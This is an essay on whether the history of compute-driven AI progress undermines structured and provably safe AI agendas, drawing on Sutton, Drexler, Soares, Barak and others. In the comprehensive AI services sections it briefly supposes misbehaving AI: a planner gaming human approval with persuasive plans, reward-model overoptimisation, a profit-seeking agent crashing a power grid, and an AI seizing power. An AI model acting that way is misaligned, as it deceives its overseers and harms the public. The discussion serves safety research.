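# The history of compute-driven AI progress as an objection to structured and provably safe AI

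## The record of general methods and the safety agendas it is used against

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, reviewed seventy years of artificial intelligence (AI) research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Methods built on researchers' own understanding of a problem kept losing to them, usually by a wide margin. Critics use this claim, known as the "bitter lesson", to object to several proposals for making advanced AI safe. These proposals depend on parts designed by people, such as an explicit model of the world or a fixed division of labour between components, and the critics argue that such designs have a long history of being overtaken.

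### What Sutton claimed

A general method, in Sutton's sense, keeps improving as people give it more computation. Sutton names two, search and learning. A program searches by working through possible courses of action and comparing where they lead. It learns by adjusting its own internal numbers in response to examples or results, so nobody has to write the rule down. In most modern systems those numbers belong to a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units. With more computation, a program can search more positions or train a bigger network on more examples, whereas a hand-written rule about when to trade a bishop in chess stays the same even on a computer a thousand times faster.

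A method's ability to use more computation matters because the cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. Over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, vastly more of it becomes available. Sutton's complaint is that researchers work as if computing power were fixed, in which case adding knowledge would be close to the only way to do better.

The price of computation has to fall exponentially because extra computation brings such poor returns. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times the computation was associated with about 242 extra points of Elo, the rating scale chess players use. A player with that lead scores roughly 80 percent against the weaker player. The next 242 points take ten times as much computation again, because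 the number of positions multiplies with each turn. With ten possible moves at each turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means a million, so this kind of search looks hopeless if the price of computation stays constant.

Sutton grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but argues that it later stops helping and then impedes progress. Encoding expertise takes time away from making search or learning scale, and researchers grow attached to the approach they have invested in. The hand-built parts also complicate a program in ways that make it less able to benefit from more computation. Sutton says that knowledge and computation tend to conflict in practice but "need not run counter to each other", a concession that defenders of hybrid designs will rely on.

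Sutton's practical advice also rests on a view about minds. He thinks that space, objects, other agents and symmetry are too complex to describe simply, and that designers should build in only the methods by which a system can discover such things for itself. This view is a greater threat than the practical advice to a safety plan that needs an explicit description of the world.

### Chess and Go

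Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described two approaches to computer chess in 1950. A program could examine every move to a fixed depth, or use chess knowledge to pick out a few promising moves and examine only those. Shannon thought the exhaustive approach impractical, and for the next 25 years or so most programmers took the selective one. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion, wrote a program called Pioneer on the theory that a player attends only to pieces that can come into contact with enemy pieces. Brute-force search displaced selective programs like this as computers got faster, according to *A More Human Way to Play Computer Chess* (2015). A turning point came in the mid-1970s, when programmers at Northwestern University found that their machine could search all the moves in less time than it needed to work out which ones to skip.

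In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. It used 480 purpose-built chips to evaluate 200 million positions a second, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026). Sutton presents this as a victory of search over knowledge, and mostly it was, but Deep Blue also relied on a lot of chess knowledge. Grandmasters supplied its opening moves, and its evaluation function, which scores positions, combined about 8,000 chess-specific features, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021).

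Chess programs kept relying on that remaining knowledge for another twenty years. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a program that replaced the handcrafted evaluation with a neural network. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding outcomes so that the system learns which actions lead to them. AlphaZero started with the rules and random play, then played against itself, with each game counting as a win, a draw or a loss. Training adjusted the network to predict the result better and to favour the moves that search had favoured, and the improved network guided the search in the next round of games. After four hours of this, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a leading conventional program.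 In a 100-game match the fully trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Most of AlphaZero's computation took place in training, and during the match it examined 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million.

The two programs ran on different hardware, so the match does not cleanly separate the effect of the method from that of the hardware. Stockfish's later development is better evidence. In August 2020 its developers added a small neural network alongside the evaluation that experts had written by hand, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains. In 2024 they deleted the handwritten evaluation altogether. Developers still use a little human judgement in choosing the network's inputs. The 2026 release, Stockfish 19, gained strength partly from new input features describing pairs of pawns.

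Computers took longer to master Go than chess. After one move by each player, a chess game can be in 400 positions and a Go game in more than 130,000, so deep exhaustive search was never feasible. Programs such as GNU Go combined a limited search with hand-written estimates of each player's influence over parts of the board, and Plaat describes them as stuck at mid-amateur level for quite some time. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go.

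In 2006 researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations of a game instead of trying them all. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, combined this search with neural networks that had learned partly from human games, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a version trained purely on games against itself. It won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee. DeepMind (2017) attributed the gain to the program no longer being "constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

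Self-play was an old idea by then. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon learned by self-play from raw board positions around 1992 and reached intermediate strength. Tesauro made it world-class by adding handcrafted heuristics and some search. This is an example of Sutton's short run, in which built-in human knowledge makes the difference. In Go, 25 years later and with far more hardware, leaving that kind of knowledge out worked better.

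Better hardware explains only part of this progress. Thompson and colleagues found that differences in computing power account for 88 percent of the variation in strength among chess programs but only 49 percent among Go programs. Some of the rest comes from new algorithms, such as Monte Carlo tree search.

### Speech and vision

Speech recognition is the closest parallel to the safety agendas, because an architecture lost there as well as a stock of expert knowledge. In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, recommended using many more sources of knowledge, at six levels from acoustics to meaning. DARPA, the US military's research agency, then paid five institutions to build systems that could recognise 1,000 words by 1976.

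Carnegie Mellon University tried both approaches to speech recognition, in its Hearsay and Dragon systems. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) contrast the two in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, and James Baker and Raj Reddy had worked on the systems themselves. Hearsay consisted of semi-autonomous modules, each with its own area of expertise, which cooperated on a transcription. In the second version, the modules posted guesses on a shared "blackboard" where other modules could improve them (Spicer, 2021, *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*). Baker's Dragon modeled every level of speech the same way, as a hidden Markov model. Such a model assumes a chain of unobserved states, such as the speech sounds in a word, each of which produces the recorded signal with some probability. A program can estimate these probabilities from recordings, so more recordings and more computation make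 a better model.

Harpy, a third system from Carnegie Mellon, met the target in the DARPA competition. It used beam search, which kept the most promising partial transcriptions at each step and discarded the rest. Sutton credits the win to statistical methods, and Huang and colleagues group Harpy with Dragon because both looked for the best overall match under one simple principle. Magerman (1994), in *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition*, dismisses Harpy as a brute-force approach that fails with a larger vocabulary, and traces the statistical revolution to a seminar on hidden Markov models in October 1980. Sutton's account therefore merges events that were several years apart, but it is right about the direction the field took. In 1987 Kai-Fu Lee's Sphinx combined Dragon's models with Harpy's search and could recognize continuous speech from speakers it had not been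 trained on. The statistical approach then dominated the field until around 2012, when deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, began to replace parts of it.

Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023) report in *End-to-End Speech Recognition* that deep learning has more than halved the rate of wrongly recognised words. Engineers first put neural networks into the existing design, which had hand-compiled pronunciation dictionaries and separate components for extracting features from the sound, modelling the sounds, modelling the language and searching for the best transcription. Later they turned to end-to-end training, which trains one system from raw input to final output without separately designed stages. Prabhavalkar and colleagues explain that the older parts had become a burden because a dictionary can contain mistakes and a component with its own training goal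 may work against getting the words right. They add that end-to-end training needs enough data for the task, so a dictionary may still help where data are scarce.

In computer vision, researchers designed the description of the image by hand. Early researchers looked for edges or for simple solids called generalised cylinders. From 1999 many used SIFT, David Lowe's procedure for finding points that a program can match from one image to another. This changed in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network that three researchers at the University of Toronto trained on graphics processors to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. Its designers therefore still assumed that neighbouring pixels are related and that a cat looks the same wherever it appears in a picture.

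When Sutton wrote in 2019, the only built-in knowledge left was convolution and a few similar invariances. The next year, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020) weakened those too in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They cut each image into patches and fed the patches, as if they were words, to a Transformer, a general-purpose network design from language processing. The results were discouraging with a modest amount of training data but excellent with much more, and they concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", where inductive bias means the assumptions built into a design before training. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) reports an experiment that used single pixels instead of patches, with no assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, and got better results than designs that keep that assumption.

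### Language models and the systems of late 2026

Large language models, neural networks that learn by predicting text, extended the pattern to a field where researchers had long relied on grammar rules and symbolic structure. According to an early 2026 commentary at Econlib, OpenAI's GPT-3 and its successors support Sutton, since they apply a generic architecture to enormous amounts of text and their gains have tracked scale more reliably than clever design. The commentary also gives a reason to doubt that scale is enough, which is that developers use human ratings to make models helpful and safe, so people have moved from encoding intelligence to steering systems that learned it. GPT-3 was an early foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers then adapt to many tasks. The strongest systems of late 2026 descend from it. They are foundation models trained further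 with reinforcement learning, and they work as agents, choosing and carrying out actions over many steps to reach a goal. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### Four agendas that depend on human design

Comprehensive AI services is Eric Drexler's model of general AI capability as many bounded services rather than one agent. People decide what each service is for, what it may use, and how it connects to the others, but the inside of a service can be entirely learned.

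The designed part of guaranteed safe AI is the method for checking a system, which consists of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, the specification states precisely which effects are acceptable, and the verifier establishes whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The system itself may come from ordinary training.

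Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. People design its training objective, and the network learns the rest.

Modular agent architectures put the structure inside a single agent. Designers divide the agent into parts, such as a memory, a planner and a component that acts, and decide what may pass between them. Any part can be a learned model, but people design the layout. Of the four agendas, this one looks most like Hearsay.

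Sutton's record compares methods by capability, so it is unclear how much it shows about designs chosen for safety. The programs in it were judged on Elo points, word error rates or the share of photographs they classified correctly. None of these scores measured whether anyone could guarantee in advance what a program would never do, and the safety agendas accept human-designed structure in order to provide that guarantee. The record could still count against them, because a safe design that falls far behind in capability may find no users, and a world model much cruder than the system it checks may miss the effects that matter.

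## The critics' argument and what the record supports

Written out as premises and conclusions, the objection runs like this:

1. General methods have repeatedly beaten methods that depended on human-designed structure.
2. Comprehensive AI services, guaranteed safe AI, Scientist AI and modular agents all depend on human-designed structure.
3. So systems that follow these plans will probably fall behind systems that do without the structure.
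4. Developers compete on capability.
5. So developers who adopt one of the plans will lose to rivals who do not, or will drop it in order to keep up.

The argument depends on "human-designed structure" meaning much the same thing in the history of AI as in the safety plans. In chess it meant, for example, a formula for the value of a bishop, while in Drexler's services it means a decision about what each service may use. Much of the disagreement is about whether these are similar enough for what happened to the first to predict what will happen to the second.

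### Lower capability, higher cost and late arrival

Someone who calls a safety plan uncompetitive could mean that it produces a weaker system, a more expensive one, or one that comes too late. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) calls these problems of performance, cost and date, and points out that their importance depends on how AI develops. If AI at some level of ability can improve itself very quickly, and whoever reaches that level first wins, a system that takes 100 days longer to build loses even if it is twice as capable and half as expensive. If AI instead spreads through the economy over several decades, a delay hardly matters, and designs that combine good performance with low cost become dominant.

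The safety plans face different objections. Rohin Shah's objection to Drexler is about capability. He argues that one system trained end to end will outperform a collection of services. The stronger objections to guaranteed safe AI are that checking an AI against a world model takes computation, and that building a good enough world model might take longer than building the AI.

Lost capability can sometimes be expressed as extra computation. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, suggests measuring how much more computation the safer system needs, at the time of use, to perform as well as its rival. He uses "tax" for any added burden of aligning an AI system, or getting it to do what people intend. If the safer system always has to produce two answers and pick the better one, the tax is 100 percent.

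Sutton's claim is about how such a tax changes over time. In the chess records, each tenfold increase in computation came with about 242 extra Elo points. A safer program that was 242 points weaker at every level of computation would always need ten times its rival's computation to match it, so the tax would be large but constant. If the safer program instead started level but gained 10 percent less from each tenfold increase, it would need about 2.2 times the rival's computation to match it after the rival's had grown a thousandfold, and about 4.6 times after a millionfold increase. If the hand-designed part stopped the program improving altogether, no amount of computation would close the gap. Sutton thinks that built-in human knowledge usually ends up having this effect.

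### Soares, Barak and a milder version

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draws a bleak conclusion from Sutton's essay. He accepts that there may be a lot to learn about how AI systems solve problems internally, but he thinks the fastest path to more powerful systems will probably remain one that "doesn't shed much light on how those systems work". Engineers can train an enormous network on an enormous amount of data without understanding the result.

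Soares expects that trying to understand a trained model will help capability before it helps safety. He guesses that the inside of the model is a mess of hacks and coincidences, and that researchers who untangle it will notice inefficiencies sooner than they learn to control what the system pursues. Someone else can then use those findings to build a stronger system, so alignment research is always catching up. Soares still thinks humanity's prospects are poor without a science of artificial minds, so he does not take this problem as a reason to trust in scale. He would prefer that people stop and look for some other route to a good future.

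This objection is mainly that structured and provably safe AI will arrive too late, and it depends on a guess about the order in which discoveries will come. Sutton's cases offer little evidence about that order, because nobody in them was trying to control a system that might have aims of its own. A commenter on Soares's post cites the Wright brothers, who worked steadily on better gliders, collected their own data when they found that much of the published aerodynamics was wrong, and solved the problem of steering quickly once they had a capable enough glider. On this view, capability work can produce the understanding needed for control.

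The Wrights could crash a glider and try again, but Soares also worries that a theory of AI minds has to work the first time an AI gets a real opportunity to seize power. A theory can predict very well in many areas and still fail in a new one, as Newtonian mechanics does near the speed of light. The same worry applies to guaranteed safe AI, because a proof about an AI's behaviour is only as good as the world model it relies on.

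Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, relies less on history. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, from January 2025, he assumes that future systems will be, to a significant extent, scaled-up versions of current ones. Researchers can therefore test safety methods now, and Barak doubts the prospects of any that "do not show signs of working for our current models". He says he is stating his views in their strongest form, without caveats.

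A structured agenda could pass Barak's test if its supporters showed something that works, even if they won no argument about chess. The test slightly disadvantages methods for problems that current models do not yet pose. It also disadvantages Barak's own goal of AI systems that comply with detailed specifications, to as many "nines" of reliability as the stakes require, because he says that nobody knows how to do this today.

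Those hopes put Barak closer to the structured agendas than his doubts suggest. He notes that engineers make complex programs safe by writing contracts for the components, so that each part can rely on the others. He would like spending on safety to grow with the reliability required, and he does not object to people writing the rules. But he is impatient, because commercial aviation took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre by a factor of about 100, and he does not think AI has that long.

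*The Sweet Lesson* draws on Sutton's essay to advise safety researchers that a safety method should work better as it gets more computation. One of its examples is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other, and a longer argument should give people more confidence that they are encouraging honesty. Another is Bengio's Scientist AI, which is meant to estimate the risk that another system's actions will cause a catastrophe. Bengio claims that this estimate converges to the correct one as computation increases. *The Sweet Lesson* therefore presents Scientist AI, one of the four structured agendas, as an attempt to follow Sutton.

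A method can use more computation and still go wrong. Developers often train a "reward model" to imitate human ratings and then train the main model to score well on it. A commenter on *The Sweet Lesson* points out that as this training continues, the score keeps rising but the quality people wanted eventually falls. A larger reward model reduces this gap. *The Sweet Lesson* therefore also requires that a procedure approach something safe as resources grow. Theorists would work out what the procedure converges to under ideal conditions, and experimenters would check whether real systems meet those conditions. Theorists still have to establish whether Bengio's procedure for Scientist AI provably converges and how fast the approximation improves.

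A supervision method that improves with computation will still fall behind if the AI it supervises improves faster. *The Sweet Lesson* requires improvement with computation but does not specify a rate, so meeting its requirement is necessary to escape the objection but probably not sufficient.

### What the winning systems kept

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner, replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson* (2019), six days after Sutton's essay came out. He points out that people designed convolution so that a network would recognise an object anywhere in a picture. He thinks that making the network learn this for itself would multiply the computation by many orders of magnitude. He also blames missing structure for some failures, such as when a network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No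 person would do this, because people know that stop signs are red.

Brooks's broader complaint is that the human effort has only moved. People choose the network's architecture and training procedure and label the images, which he regards as another way of building in knowledge. He would judge a method by its total cost, including that labour and the electricity.

His main example is weaker now, because Transformers trained on enough images later worked without convolution. That fits Sutton's view that human knowledge helps for a while.

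Brooks has since made a more careful version of the argument in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). He concedes that leaving as much as possible to learning was critical in speech and vision, and that speech researchers had to drop their explicit models of speech sounds. But engineers still prepare the data. For speech, they typically cut a recording into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each one into frequency bands, using techniques from telephone research into what a human listener needs to hear. Language models receive text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 for English.

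Brooks expects robots that learn hand skills from video alone to fail, because nobody has a comparable way of recording touch. He describes a woman who needed seven seconds to take a match from a box and light it, and four times as long when her fingertips were anaesthetised.

A critic can accept nearly all of this. The design Brooks describes mostly determines the form in which data reaches the network, and even there a program chooses the tokens by counting which pieces of text are common. Engineers have left most of the rest to learning, but the safety plans require people to design much more than the input.

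The tree search in Go programs is a better example for the defenders. Search is one of Sutton's general methods, so its survival is to be expected, but AlphaGo Zero's search also used the exact rules of Go to work out which position each move would lead to. Those rules are a complete world model written by people, and they made the program stronger. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned its own model of what moves lead to, so even this human knowledge was dispensable. MuZero kept the same structure, though, in which one part predicts consequences and a search uses the predictions.

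Sutton likes designs of this kind. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an agent has four parts: a policy for deciding what to do, a value function for estimating how well things are going, a perception component for working out the current situation, and a "transition model" for predicting the results of the agent's actions. The agent learns the transition model by acting and seeing what happens. Sutton's own design therefore includes a world model, but he objects to people supplying its contents.

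This concession helps the case for guaranteed safe AI and modular agents, but only partly. A learned world model may be as hard to interpret as the network it has to check, which would make it of little use to a verifier. Layouts chosen by designers have also lost before, including Hearsay's modules and the separate stages of later speech recognisers. The record is therefore strong evidence against writing a system's contents by hand, but mixed evidence about deciding how to divide it into parts.

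### Whether language models follow the lesson

Sutton is not sure that language models prove him right, although critics often treat them as the latest proof. He agreed with Patel that they use massive computation, then added that they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". They learn from what people wrote, whereas he wants systems to learn from what happens when they act. He expects such systems to overtake language models, which would be one more instance of the bitter lesson. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls language models a positive example because they scaled enormously and a negative one because the internet is finite.

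In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Anna Rogers (2026) distinguishes a "soft" reading of Sutton, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically done worse than methods relying on computation, from a "hard" one, that scale is enough. She doubts that language models support even the soft reading. A Go program can generate any number of games to learn from, but language models depend on text that people wrote. Text generated by another model still depends on human writing, because that model learned from it. Developers also select training data to do well on particular benchmarks, which Rogers compares to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand.

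If Rogers is right, the first premise of the objection has a very large exception, but that exception gives the safety plans only limited support. The knowledge in a language model comes from billions of sentences that people wrote for other reasons. Nobody organised it into parts and interfaces, and it is hard to inspect. The continued importance of human knowledge in this form is not evidence that a hand-designed world model or a fixed division of labour will last.

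Others reject Sutton's description altogether. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, calls it deeply confused and the claim that language models have no goals absurd. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy answers that animals do not learn from scratch either, because evolution has already supplied much of what they need, as Mowshowitz reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. The strongest systems of late 2026 also still start from human text, and this has not yet held them back in the way Sutton predicted.

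Sutton's forecast still matters for anyone who wants to combine his lesson with Barak's test. Barak trusts experiments on current models because he expects future systems to resemble them. If Sutton is right about learning from experience, future systems may be quite different, and a safety method's success on a language model in 2026 will be weaker evidence than Barak hopes. A critic can use either forecast against a structured agenda, but would find it hard to use both at once.

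### Whether the pattern will continue

The record covers a period in which skilled researchers were scarce and computation kept getting cheaper. Patel asked Sutton what happens when AI systems can do the research. He suggested that the supply of researchers would then grow along with computation, and that it might make sense to have millions of them craft specialised solutions by hand. Sutton replied that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo by dropping human knowledge and learning from experience, so he saw no reason to bring in other agents' expertise. But he also said that the bitter lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years".

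Patel's suggestion matters most for guaranteed safe AI, since AI systems could do much of the work of building a world model. One commenter on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper that set out the agenda, thinks that manually building a readable world model as smart as the AI it checks is very likely to be "totally unworkable even with vast amounts of AI labor". Defenders reply that people don't have to build the model by hand and that it doesn't have to predict as well as the AI.

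Further falls in the price of computation are also less certain than they were. Brooks wrote in 2019 that some chip designers saw the doubling time for computation on a chip lengthening from one year to twenty. So far developers have made up for any slowdown by spending more, on a scale that Econlib compares to the Manhattan Project. Sutton's own argument implies that adding human knowledge would become attractive again if growth in computation stopped, but it would be unwise to base a safety plan on that happening.

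### Structure for winning and structure for checking

The most serious gap in the historical argument is that it overlooks the difference between structure meant to raise a score and structure meant to support a guarantee. Stockfish's developers lost nothing they wanted when they deleted the handwritten evaluation, because a learned one did the same job better. But making a system stronger does not replace a safety specification, which is there to support a guarantee.

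A critic can answer that a restriction reduces performance by the same amount whatever the reason for it. A faulty pronunciation dictionary would have lowered accuracy just as much if engineers had kept it because they could inspect it. This seems right, so Sutton's lesson applies even to restrictions adopted for safety. But a chess program that is 200 points weaker because of its handwritten part gets no benefit in return, while a safety plan with the same handicap may be worth using if the guarantee is real and somebody values it enough.

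Scale may also help less with guarantees than with the scores in Sutton's examples. Elo ratings and word error rates are averages, while a guarantee covers the worst case. Econlib describes a January 2026 model by the economist Joshua Gans in which greater scale improves average quality but leaves confident mistakes scattered among tasks that look very similar to ones the system does well. If the model is right, a lead in average performance may not carry over to the worst case. The model is theoretical, so it shows how this could happen but not how large the remaining risk is.

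Whether a handicap is fatal then depends on the premise about competition. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike thinks even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can switch easily. For AI systems that do alignment research, which do not have to win customers, he thinks developers might accept a tax of ten or even a hundred times. Capability in a market also includes being easy to direct. On average, human evaluators significantly preferred a version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

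### What would answer the objection

A structured agenda first has to show that its structure rules out harmful behaviour and not much else. The first commenter on Brooks's post describes the general problem, saying that the trick is to encode knowledge that "constrains incorrect solutions but not correct solutions", and that it is not at all obvious how to do this. A limit on which accounts a system may use is more likely to meet this condition than a rule about how it must plan, because many good plans will fit within the limit, while the rule may exclude the best ones.

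Its supporters also have to show that people will not need to keep extending the hand-designed part as AI improves. If every new generation of AI needs another few years of expert work on the world model, Sutton's argument applies in full. It applies much less if people specify only the form of the model and the standard of proof, and computation supplies the rest.

Both claims can be tested on current models, and doing so would partly satisfy Barak. Researchers could build a system with and without the structure at several scales, and measure how much extra computation the structured version needs to match the other at each scale. A comparison at only one scale would not show whether that extra share grows. If it stayed at 10 percent as computation grew a thousandfold, that would be a good answer to Sutton, although on Leike's estimate a company could still lose many of its customers.

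## Comprehensive AI services: structure between systems

In comprehensive AI services, people design the structure between AI systems and leave the inside of each system to learning. Drexler (2019) proposed this in *Reframing Superintelligence* as an alternative to the usual picture of advanced AI, in which a single agent with artificial general intelligence (AGI) keeps improving itself until it outperforms people at everything. He meant the model partly as a forecast, since companies already sold AI as services, and partly as advice, since he thought it safer. Critics in 2019 mostly disputed the forecast, and one based the objection on a version of the bitter lesson.

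### Services, training and research

A service performs a task for a client, with limited resources and in a limited time. Drexler's favourite example, translation, illustrates how a system can have broad knowledge without broad goals. A superb translation system would need to know a lot of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to turn one text into another, and then it would stop. A collection of services becomes general once it includes services that develop new ones. If a client wants something that no existing service does, the development services help to clarify the request, build and test a system for it, and upgrade it later.

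Much of the model depends on separating learning from performance. People usually do both together, but an expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories would still be an expert. AI developers routinely train a system and then release a fixed version, which is easier to predict than one that changes in use. They can also pool experience from many copies. If a thousand cars send their driving data to one training centre, the centre gathers experience a thousand times faster than a single car would, and engineers can test each new version before any car runs it.

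Drexler expected AI to speed up AI research, perhaps explosively, without any agent improving itself. He reasoned that AI would gradually automate human tasks, including those that make up AI research. Designing chips, writing benchmarks and searching for better network designs are only loosely connected, and none needs a system that can do everything. People can set the objectives and monitor the results from outside the research process, so in Drexler's view their oversight need not slow it down.

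People would still want agents, to drive cars for instance. Drexler treated agents as products that the services develop for particular jobs, rather than as the source of progress. He thought a general, self-modifying agent would be harder to build than the services and would offer customers nothing extra. But he saw "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous agents, and he expected somebody to build an AGI unless others actively prevented it. A system with internet access and the objective of moving money into an account could profit by betting against a company and then crashing a power grid.

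Drexler accepts that end-to-end training is powerful within a task, and he would use it to build services, but he doubts that it would be efficient across many unrelated tasks. A driving system trained only on roads will rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, which is common in playgrounds, so it would do better to draw on a separate model of how people behave. He also cites a 2017 translation network in which a managing component sent fragments of each sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The example shows that a learned system can benefit from dividing its labour, but it helps Drexler less than he suggests. The experts developed peculiar specialities in training that no designer had chosen, and safety in his model depends on people knowing what each part is for.

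### Splitting up the search for a cancer drug

Nate Soares had used curing cancer as an example of a goal that is dangerous to give a superintelligent system, which might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replied that biomedical research is not one task. His account of that research, combined with his design for AI engineering services, suggests an arrangement something like this:

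| Service | Input | Output | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | A request for a drug against a certain tumour | A specification covering patients, tolerable side effects and budget | Doctors and patients confirm that it describes what they want |
| Target search | The specification and published data | Proteins worth attacking, with the evidence | A rival service looks for contrary evidence |
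| Molecule design | One protein and a limit on toxicity | Candidate molecules | A separate model predicts toxicity, and chemists test samples |
| Trial planning | Laboratory results | Several plans with their costs, benefits and risks | Regulators and ethics boards approve or reject them |

The molecule designer can be an enormous network that nobody understands. It receives a description of a protein and returns chemical structures, and it has no access to patients or money. Monitors can also watch which other services it uses. In Drexler's example, a system for organising food production should trigger a warning if it starts using services for synthesising neurotoxins. Such a warning would be harder to set up in drug discovery, where the work includes studying toxic molecules.

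The trial planner raises a different problem, because it could learn to produce plans that are persuasive rather than good. Drexler proposes scoring each plan on the result expected if people accept it. If a rejected plan produces no benefit, a planner scored on the benefit it actually brings about has an expected score equal to the probability of acceptance times the benefit given acceptance, so it can raise its score by exaggerating. Scoring it only on the benefit given acceptance removes that incentive. Drexler adds that competition may still favour systems whose advice is appealing but wrong.

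Even with all these checks, every service could meet its specification and the drug could still fail because the target search chose the wrong protein. The network that designs the molecule might also have learned something about the protein that matters for the trial but that its output format can't express. Expanding the format would let the network pass on more of this information, but would also make the exchange harder for people to check.

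### The objections of 2019

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised the bitter lesson in a summary of Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence*, published under the same title. In his view, deep learning had shown that end-to-end training outperforms structured approaches wherever it is possible. It had already done so in vision and language, and he thought robotics would follow. Shah agreed that services would come first, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and to need less computation. But he expected a single AGI agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

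The order matters because Drexler wanted people to use very capable services to prepare defences before any AGI appeared. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why nobody would assemble an AGI from the services, or hire services to design one, as soon as they could. Shah answered that existing methods produced systems with short time horizons, and it was unclear how to train one to plan for the very long term. Dai then asked why this breakthrough should come later than the ones the services required. Shah conceded that Drexler's arguments on this point were not strong enough that everyone should believe them. He also had his own doubt about separating learning from performance, since a system with an external memory can keep learning or planning while people use it.

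In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argues that Drexler faces a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe one by one and weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo accepts modules but objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it connects to the others, because people are not smart enough to know the best way to divide up thinking. For example, while writing his post he kept relying on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which changed as he wrote, and he could not see how one service would pass such an impression to another. Drexler can't easily give up the requirement because, as Ngo points out, if the parts didn't need known tasks, the lobes of a human brain would count as services.

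Ngo also expects services to merge when they need similar abilities, because one system would be more efficient than several. And something has to combine the services for each new task. In the cancer example, this overseer would decide which protein to pursue, when to give up on it and how to spend the budget. It would need broad knowledge, long plans and control over the other services, which makes it a lot like the agent Drexler wanted to avoid. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into services too, which would bring the argument back to whether the division is competitive.

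Peter McCluskey was more sympathetic. In *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), he estimated that having people check the subtasks might delay a cancer cure by anything from hours to months. He thought most people would accept that delay, but the example unsettled him because it came close to a real incentive for using an agent. He was also unsure about modularity, which usually makes software easier to develop, because machine-learning systems often relearn from scratch what they could have delegated. He proposed self-driving cars as a test of whether Drexler was right, in which case a car's driving software should contain more than ten independently trained modules rather than fewer. He looked briefly for the answer but didn't find it.

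He also suggested treating it as a warning sign if developers had to give their systems broad goals to compete, since that would show that something was wrong with the services model and that the risk was high. He was about 50 percent confident that the model, plus a normal degree of vigilance, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe from AI.

### Hanson's reply from economics

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson answered all three critics. He compares their expectations with those of Marx and Engels, who thought each industry would end up under one monopolist. Economists have since studied when a firm does better to make something itself than to buy it. Making it is usually better if the work needs tight coordination with the firm's main decisions, or if a useful contract would be hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient, so most scholars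 don't expect unregulated firms to become huge.

Hanson sees the same mistake in software, where beginners overestimate how easy it is to build a large system without much structure. He grants that machine-learning systems have less visible structure than the programs they replaced, but he thinks it is a vast exaggeration to conclude that far more capable systems will have little internal structure.

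Hanson's opponents can also use his rule. Ngo's changing impression of Drexler's ideas, for example, would be hard to put in a contract, so by Hanson's reasoning it should stay inside one system. The comparison with firms also has a weakness. A company employs separate chemists and accountants largely because one person would take too long to learn both jobs, but a large model can learn both, and its developer can then copy it for little more than the cost of the hardware to run it.

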